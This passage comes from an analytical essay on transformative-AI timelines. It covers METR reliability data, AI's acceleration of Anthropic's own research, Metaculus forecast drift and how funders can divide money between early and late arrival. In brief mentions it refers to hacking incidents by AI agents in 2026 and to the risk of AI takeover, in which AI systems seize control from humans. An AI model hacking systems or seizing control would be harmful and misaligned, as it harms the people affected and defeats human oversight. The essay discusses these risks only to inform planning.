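| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |

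From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the length at 50% more than doubled, while the length at 80% grew by less than half. Higher standards cut the length much further. Suppose the chance of success on a task of length t follows the usual S-shaped curve

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

where h is the length at 50% success and k sets how steeply success falls. The two figures for Opus 4.6 give a k of about 0.6. On that curve, the model would be 90% reliable on tasks of up to 18 minutes and 99% reliable only on tasks of about 19 seconds. The last number goes well beyond the data, since a few faulty test questions could keep any model below 99%. Still, it shows why a company can be impressed by an AI system and yet unwilling to leave it alone with a long job.

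METR's measurements are also reaching their limit. The 95% confidence interval for the length of tasks that Opus 4.6 completes with 50% success runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. METR last logged an update in May, so its chart lacks the models released since.

Reliability is nevertheless improving quickly. Todd says most forecasters expected the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April. Many uses also need less reliability than driving does. A programmer can run a test and try again, much as the European Commission's translators corrected Systran's output, but a self-driving car can't try again. AI clearly shows this sign, but unreliability should delay some uses far more than others.

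### Substitutes

Cheap uranium undercut breeder reactors, and expert systems lost customers to ordinary software. A comparable rival to AI is hard to find. Its main competitor in most jobs is human work, which does not get cheaper or faster every few months. Cheap open models can take customers from expensive ones, which matters to investors, but those customers would still be using AI.

The closest thing to a substitute for fully autonomous AI may be less autonomous AI. Carmakers that failed to deliver driverless cars still sell driver assistance, and most companies may likewise be content with AI that helps employees. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar, with people shifting to specifying and supervising AI's work, because poorly controlled systems make too many errors to be profitable. AI could then be very useful for a long time without transforming the economy as quickly as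 forecast.

### AI's part in its own development

Unlike fusion plants, AI systems help to build their successors, so AI might speed up its own arrival. This is probably its most important difference from the six late technologies.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and saw results from unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied the AI use for free.

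METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

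Other reasonable analyses put the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models lowered it to 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look better. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

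Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions as a way to avoid providing "a roadmap for others to go faster". That may be a good reason, but the public still has to rely mainly on METR's judgement.

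Anthropic employees believe the gains are much larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR regards such polls as very weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

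A 12-fold gain on some tasks can amount to only a doubling overall. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole would take 0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12, or about half, of the original time. The slower part then limits progress, as the hard words did in Bar-Hillel's half-finished translations. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in this conclusion.

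Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company meets when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

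### Do the dates recede?

The forecasting site Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI. The easier one concerns a "weakly general" system. An older wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, required a single program to pass a conversation test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game from less than 100 hours of play. The harder question adds tasks such as answering expert-level questions and assembling a Lego set.

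The first row of the table comes from two Metaculus questions from 2020, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which are a few weeks apart. Metaculus supplies both the June 2026 values and the October ones.

| Forecast made | Weakly general AI | Drift | First general AI | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July and August 2025 | May 2027 | | July 2032 | |
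| June 2026 | June 2028 | 1.2 | February 2033 | 0.7 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | −2.3 | November 2030 | −6.5 |

Until June 2026, the forecast date for the easier question, on weakly general AI, moved later faster than time passed, as fusion's had. Four months later, most of that drift had disappeared. Over the whole period, the date moved later by about 0.3 years per year for the easier question and earlier by about 1.4 years per year for the harder one.

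The resemblance is weaker still over a longer period. The Decoder reported a median forecast of January 2026 for weakly general AI, about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020, which puts that earlier forecast at around 2051. January 2026 passed without the question being settled, so the newer forecast has slipped, but the date is still more than 20 years earlier than the one forecast in 2020.

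The October forecast's lower quartile, the date by which forecasters together saw a 25% chance of arrival, was 23 September 2026, a month before the forecast was made. Some forecasters may think that a system already qualifies but that nobody has tested it, and others may not have updated their entries. Either way, the date depends partly on how people apply the rules.

Professional forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, put the 50% point for a "superhuman AI researcher" at the end of 2028. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI systems than the best human researchers.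 In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027.

METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change. The forecasters calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance. A surprise that large should move a forecast, but it also shows that the model behind the earlier dates was wrong, and the forecasters have not settled why. Their new forecast relies heavily on a single uncertain estimate. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people are overreacting, and puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

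Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. They stated this condition at the time, as Gould did with fusion funding, so a later arrival after a deliberate slowdown should not count against them. The condition could matter, because Anthropic's Amodei called for a voluntary slowdown after several hacking incidents by AI agents in 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. Anyone planning around a forecast date still has to allow for the chance that companies or governments will act on such calls.

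### Forecasts made since 2016

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a school essay. By 2023, six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, so the forecasts looked well calibrated.

A repeat of the survey in 2022 was much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than forecast and none later, although some of the nine had already happened when the researchers answered. ChatGPT met five others three months after the survey, when the experts had expected them to take four to ten years. Alexander suspects that respondents in both surveys gave whatever distance sounded reasonable for a task of that difficulty. The forecast for the median milestone moved three years later over the six years between the surveys, a drift of 0.5. Guessing this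 way would not have visibly hurt accuracy in 2016, but by 2022 several "medium-hard" tasks were months away or already done.

Later forecasts have missed in both directions. The table combines results from Todd, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), and Epoch AI, which scored 421 mostly junior forecasters with short timelines.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome | Error |
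|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics benchmark, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | almost none |
| Software benchmark, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | too fast |
| Cybersecurity benchmark, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | too slow |
| Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too slow |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem, 2025 | 2% | 0.6% | too fast |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | about 2054 | 2026, unconfirmed | too slow |
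| Radiologists obsolete (Hinton) | 2021 | not yet | too fast |

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and earn revenue, and overestimated how quickly it would change things outside the industry. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found a similar split in an earlier tournament. Across 69 resolved questions, most of which came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT, forecasters underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto found no overall bias.

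The people who build AI have tended to overpromise slightly. Todd thinks someone would have done well by taking what company leaders said would happen in six months and allowing six to 18. The Ledger shows a worse record for prominent people, with misses in four of the five forecasts it has settled. The misses include Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90% of code and Sam Altman's about AI agents joining the workforce in 2025. But the Ledger collects the highest-profile predictions, so its sample has the same selection bias as a list of famous late technologies.

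Some former sceptics have changed their minds because of this record. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews regrets a 2015 article that treated worry about AI as a distraction. He had assumed that banks, insurers and mainstream scientists would be preparing if a great change were coming, and concluded that such institutions predict less well than he had thought. His sample favours the people who turned out to be right, since he met them at a conference where AI was already the main concern. His employer also funds work on AI safety. He still doubts the more extreme forecasts, such as 30% annual economic growth.

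### "Such forecasts are usually late, so this one will be"

The argument from the historical record has three premises:

1. Transformative AI belongs with the technologies that forecasters promised too early.
2. Forecasts about those technologies usually came late.
3. Nothing about today's AI is different enough to change the result.

The second premise is true of the six cases, but only because historians picked them for it. A run of failures is also weaker evidence than it seems, since every technology that arrives late has one behind it. An old formula, Laplace's rule of succession, shows how much weight such a run deserves if nothing else is known. After N years without success, the chance of success within the next m years is

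m ÷ (N + m + 1)

AI research is about 70 years old, which gives a chance of 10 ÷ 81, or about 12%, for the next ten years. After 700 years of failure, the chance would be only 1.4%. If we count effort instead of years, and the next decade brings as much research and computing as the previous seven together, the chance is about 50%. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes a more careful version of this method, which in 2021 gave a best guess of 8% for general AI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Open Philanthropy, where he was then a co-head, produced that estimate. All of these estimates are deliberately made without considering what AI systems can do.

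The first premise is where most of the disagreement lies, because AI fits several reference classes with very different records.

| Reference class | What happened |
|---|---|
| The six famous late technologies | Late, reduced or still awaited |
| Dated forecasts of human-level AI, 1957 to 1970 | Every one clearly due has failed |
| Forecasts that an information technology would exist in working form | About 80 to 87% right |
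| Forecasts of AI test results since 2016 | More often too slow than too fast |
| General-purpose technologies such as electricity | Transformative, but over decades |

Some people conclude that the choice of reference class determines the answer. Fisher and Severini give the example of Ray Kurzweil, who accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, but argues that progress as a whole keeps accelerating because new technologies take over from old ones. A sceptic can look at the same history, treat AI as one technology among many and expect it to level off. Fisher and Severini think that those who call transformation inevitable have the heavier burden of argument, and that the more modest claim that it is likely if current trends continue is easier to defend.

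The choice of reference class is limited, though, because the class has to match the threshold of the forecast. The good record of information technology is evidence about what AI systems will be able to do, while the slow spread of electricity is evidence about how quickly the economy will change. As an illustration, someone might give the capability an 80% chance of arriving by a certain date and, if it does, the economic change a 30% chance of following by then, which puts the whole forecast at 24%. Splitting the forecast this way lets people who prefer different classes see which part they disagree about.

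The best reasons to expect a different result on the third premise are the measured trends, the revenue and AI's help with its own development. The first two are weaker than they look, because nuclear power in 1972 also had rapidly growing capacity and eager customers, and the official forecast was still twelve times too high. None of the six technologies helped develop itself as AI does, so the six cases provide no evidence of how much that matters.

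Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better AI will still be slowed by the need to learn from real use, as Waymo's cars were, because much of the knowledge that organisations depend on is private or unwritten. Their opponents reply that a system good enough at research might acquire general skills that transfer to other work with little practice. Progress on easily checked tasks, such as mathematics and well-specified programming, fits both views. Results on long, messy jobs inside ordinary companies would show which view is right, but the best public figures on such work, from OpenAI and Google, cover only the AI companies themselves.

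## How to plan when transformative AI may come late

It may take years to learn how well AI handles long, messy jobs in ordinary companies. Funders and people choosing a career have to commit money and time before then, but they can plan in a way that allows for late arrival:

1. State the probability that transformative AI will arrive by a fixed date.
2. Adjust it for the historical record.
3. Sort the options into those that pay only if arrival is early, only if it is late, or in both cases.
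4. Divide the money or time among them.
5. Write down in advance what would change the division.

### The probability

Suppose a funder sees a 60% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2032. That is close to Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast. *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, divides Kokotajlo's forecast into presidential terms, and the first two add up to 63% by January 2033. But Kokotajlo was forecasting AI that matches the best human experts at virtually all mental work, which could come years before the economy changes. Ord sees a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, and his median date is 2038.

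For the estimate based on the record, the funder might take 30%, a round number from a wide range. Laplace's rule gives about 8% for the next six years if it counts the calendar years of AI research, and about 50% for the next ten if it counts effort. Giving the record a quarter of the weight produces

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 30% = 52.5%

The weight of a quarter is a judgement. It is fairly low because historians chose the famous cases for their lateness and because forecasts about AI since 2016 have missed in both directions. A weight of half would give 45%. Anyone who has already lowered their forecast because earlier ones failed should skip this step to avoid counting the record twice.

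### The options

Most of these examples come from Ord's essay and from Forethought's note on early and late arrival.

| Pays mainly if arrival is early | Pays mainly if arrival is late | Pays in both cases |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed safety plans that use today's techniques | A doctorate or foundational research | Skills that transfer between jobs |
| Influence over the companies that lead now | Support for politicians in junior offices | Researchers who can change subject |
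| Shares in those companies | An AI safety field in China | Institutions that can change course |

Few options belong entirely in one column. Options in the first column also lose value as the companies and politicians they are built around are replaced. Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote.

### Dividing 100 units

A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so that every doubling of spending adds the same benefit. Let p be the probability of early arrival and x the number of units, out of 100, that the funder spends on options that need it. If early and late arrival matter equally, the expected benefit is

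p × ln(x) + (1 − p) × ln(100 − x)

One more unit adds about p ÷ x if it goes to the early options and (1 − p) ÷ (100 − x) if it goes to the late ones. As long as one of these is larger, moving money towards it raises the total. At the best division they are equal, which gives

x = 100 × p

The early options therefore get 60 units before the adjustment for the record and 52.5 after it.

An error of this size does very little harm. If 52.5% is the right probability, a funder who spends 60 of 100 units on early options does as much good as one who divides 99 units perfectly. A funder who spends 95 on early options does only as much good as one who divides 47 perfectly. Allowing for late arrival therefore matters much more than getting the percentage exactly right.

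Options that help whether transformative AI comes early or late make the date matter even less. If doubling spending on them is worth half as much as doubling spending on whichever of the other two groups turns out to help, the early options, the late options and those that help in both cases get money in the proportions 0.525 to 0.475 to 0.5. Early options then get 35 units, late ones about 32 and the rest about 33, and the adjustment for the record moves five units instead of 7.5.

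The rule applies to the whole field's money, so a small funder has to consider how others have spent theirs. If others have put 600 units into early options and 300 into late ones, a newcomer with 100 units brings the total to 1,000. The best division of that total is 525 for early options and 475 for late ones, so the newcomer should spend everything on late ones. Ord suspects that people working on AI safety may already be betting on early arrival, while governments prepare too little for it.

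A career can't be divided this way, so a person has to compare expected payoffs. For example, a government post might be worth 10 if transformative AI arrives early and 4 if it arrives late, while a doctorate might be worth 1 if it arrives early and 16 if it arrives late. With a 60% chance of early arrival, the post is worth 7.6 and the doctorate 7.0. With a 52.5% chance, the post is worth about 7.2 and the doctorate 8.1. The doctorate is the better choice below about 57%, so lowering the estimate from 60% to 52.5% because of the historical record changes the decision.

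### When the stakes differ

If extra spending does k times as much good in the early case as in the late one, the best division satisfies

x ÷ (100 − x) = k × p ÷ (1 − p)

The table gives the units for early options.

| Stakes in the early case | p = 60% | p = 52.5% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as high (k = 0.5) | 43 | 36 | 18 |
| Equal (k = 1) | 60 | 52.5 | 30 |
| Twice as high (k = 2) | 75 | 69 | 46 |

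Doubling the stakes moves about 16 units, more than twice as many as adjusting for the historical record does. Two funders who agree on the date but disagree about the stakes can therefore reasonably spend their money very differently.

Two Forethought researchers each judged how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. One rated the future 29% better if AI research were fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027, and the other rated it 54% better, mainly because a sudden early transition makes it easier for a handful of people to take power. If someone could reduce the risk of takeover twice as much in the early case, k would be between 1.3 (2 ÷ 1.54) and 1.55 (2 ÷ 1.29), and early options would get 59 to 63 units.

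Forethought concludes that experienced people who can start work on takeover risk today should focus on early arrival, while funders should focus on arrival around 2035. It tentatively suggests later dates, such as 2045, for people trying to improve the future in other ways. The researchers admit they could easily have rated the early case best on a different day.

### Options that cannot wait

The rule so far assumes that the funder spends everything now, but money for late arrival can sometimes wait. Suppose a slow project costs c and pays only if arrival is late. Starting it now wastes c if AI comes early, which has probability p. Waiting until 2032 avoids that risk, but if arrival is late, the delay destroys some of the project's value, an amount L. Starting now is better when

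L > c × p ÷ (1 − p)

At a probability of 52.5%, a project that costs 10 units should start now if waiting would lose more than 11 units of value. At 60%, the threshold is 15 units. A doctorate often passes this test, because someone who starts six years later has six fewer years to use it. Spending a research grant fund now may not pass, since the unspent money would earn interest.

If half of the late options can't wait, the funder spends 52.5 units on early options and 23.75 on slow projects, and keeps 23.75 in reserve. Early options then get 69% of the money spent now but only 52.5% of the whole plan. Outsiders who see only the current grants could easily mistake this for a bet on early arrival, which it would be without the reserve.

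### Arguments about timing

People who want to prioritize early arrival rely on the same asymmetry, since by 2033 it would be too late to prepare for AI that arrived in 2028. Ord accepts that the world is least prepared for early arrival, but adds that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which can matter more than the chance of finishing too late. Forethought notes that work aimed at early arrival also builds a group of researchers who could turn to other problems if AI comes late.

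Ord drew a different conclusion in an earlier essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), which is about threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He argued that people see distant threats poorly, so specific research done too soon may address the wrong risk or duplicate work that others would have done anyway. Such research could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same work done later. Training, recruitment, changes of direction, and research whose stages must be done in order all benefit from an early start. He thought an hour of early recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He therefore recommended spending about a decade building up people, money and influence, then doing more direct research.

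Readers objected that people who only talk about doing research attract others who do the same. One also argued that AI might come in 10 years or 50, and that an early researcher would make a larger difference in the 10-year case if most safety work starts after 20 years. When Ord wrote, surveyed experts' median dates for human-level AI were 2040 to 2050. His decade of preparation ended in 2024, so by his timetable direct work should start now, even if AI arrives late.

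Slow work can still be worth doing when transformative AI might arrive first. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, so with a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes sooner, it keeps 80% of its expected value. If a funder sees a 52.5% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2032, a six-year project keeps only 47.5% of its expected value and must be 2.1 times as valuable as a quick one to compete. If the chance is 60%, it must be 2.5 times as valuable. Ord thinks a person's best option is often several times better than the next, and guesses that an option that takes five to ten years would still be the best about half the time.

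He also draws on his own experience. After *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he thought there was no time for another, and he now believes he gave that argument too much weight. Giving What We Can, the charity pledge he helped start in 2009, has passed 10,000 members. These are successes picked from one career, so they show that slow work can succeed but not how often it does.

Another argument for slow work is that plans for early arrival have failed before. If a forecast date moves a year later every year, a person who rejects every project that would finish after that date will never start a long one. A critic made this complaint in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* (2025), addressed to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible and fund much AI safety work. The critic noted that Metaculus had moved its date for general AI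 from 2030 to 2033 within a year. At that rate the date would be 2057 by 2033, though the critic conceded that this extrapolation was ridiculous. The Metaculus date has since moved back to 2030. The critic also claimed that generative AI could do little of practical value for businesses, which is hard to reconcile with the industry's revenue since then.

One commenter replied that even a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade would justify a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year for AI safety. Others disagreed, because the money might do more against other catastrophes, and because some AI safety proposals, such as sabotaging rival countries' projects, could make the world more dangerous. The commenter also assumed that the field was small, and it has grown a great deal since.

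### What funders say

Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) is one of the largest funders of AI safety. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger admitted that people who expected transformative AI to arrive early had predicted AI progress much more accurately than he had. He was still spreading the organisation's money across many possible futures. If he had to choose, he would put longer-term growth ahead of a large increase in AI grants in 2026. He also pointed out that bubbles form when people expect a trend to continue because it has continued so far.

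The increase had come anyway a few months later. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that commitments to AI safety, security and the growth of the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. One team now plans for transformative AI within a few years, while the other teams hedge across different dates. The head of this grantmaking thinks most of it is "worth doing even under long timelines".

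Some reasons to move quickly hold whenever transformative AI arrives. Organisations need time to hire and plan, and Coefficient Giving expects many new donors whose money they should be ready to use. Its early grants support this. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a students' side project that became a training programme for AI safety researchers. Over about seven years, the programme grew from five fellows in its first group to around 100 at a time, and it reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field. These researchers are useful whether AI comes early or late.

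The new donors' wealth depends on how well AI companies do. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. When Coefficient Giving announced $1 billion for the charity evaluator GiveWell in July 2026, it warned that much of the future money depended on "extremely volatile assets" and might never appear.

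If AI disappoints, these donors' shares will probably fall just when slow work needs their money. A funder should therefore invest its reserve for late arrival outside AI companies. A reserve of 23.75 units held in AI shares would shrink to 9.5 units if the shares lost 60% of their value.

Watney, who recently became Coefficient Giving's head of public policy, argues in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* for hedging across possible AI futures by building institutions that can adapt to new information, so that mistakes can still be fixed.

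### Investments that depend on early arrival

Complementary investments also need to be judged by what they would be worth if transformative AI came late. Suppose one costs 10 units and pays 20 if transformative AI arrives by 2032. The table gives its expected gain or loss in units for three cases.

| If arrival is late | p = 60% | p = 52.5% |
|---|---|---|
| The owner can resell it for 4 | +3.6 | +2.4 |
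| It is worth nothing | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Upkeep and disposal cost another 3 | +0.8 | −0.9 |

Adjusting for the historical record turns a gain into a loss only in the last row. Britain's separated plutonium belongs in that row, and IBM's reusable mainframes belong in the first. Someone preparing for AI should prefer general computing skills over expertise in one company's product, and a short lease over owning a building that nobody else would want.

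Part of the reserve should keep a core team of trained people together through a slump, so that the field does not lose its specialists as American machine translation did. At 3 units a year, a reserve of 23.75 units would pay for that team for almost eight years.

### When to change the plan

If the 52.5% chance of arrival from 2027 to 2032 reflects a constant yearly chance, that chance is about 12% in each year that transformative AI has not yet arrived. One year without it is therefore likely and no reason to abandon the plan, but several such years do matter. The table assumes that the funder learns nothing else and that the stakes are equal.

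| Review | Chance of arrival by the end of 2032 | Units for early options, per 100 left |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 52.5% | 52.5 |
| End of 2028 | 39% | 39 |
| End of 2030 | 22% | 22 |

This works only if the funder keeps the date fixed. Moving the date to 2034 at the end of 2028, so that the chance stays at 52.5%, introduces a drift of 1. New evidence might justify that, but the passing of two years alone does not. If the yearly chance of arrival rises over time, as it would if AI is speeding up its own development, the figures should fall more slowly at first.

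A funder could also set these rules in advance:

- If independent tests show AI completing week-long jobs reliably in ordinary companies, raise the funder's own forecast.
- If that forecast has moved later at two reviews in a row, raise the weight on the record from a quarter to a half.
- If governments or companies deliberately slow AI down, lower the probability for 2032, but leave the weight on the record alone.

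The reviewer should be someone who would not lose a job or a grant by answering honestly. The commission that supervised Japan's breeder programme did not meet this standard.
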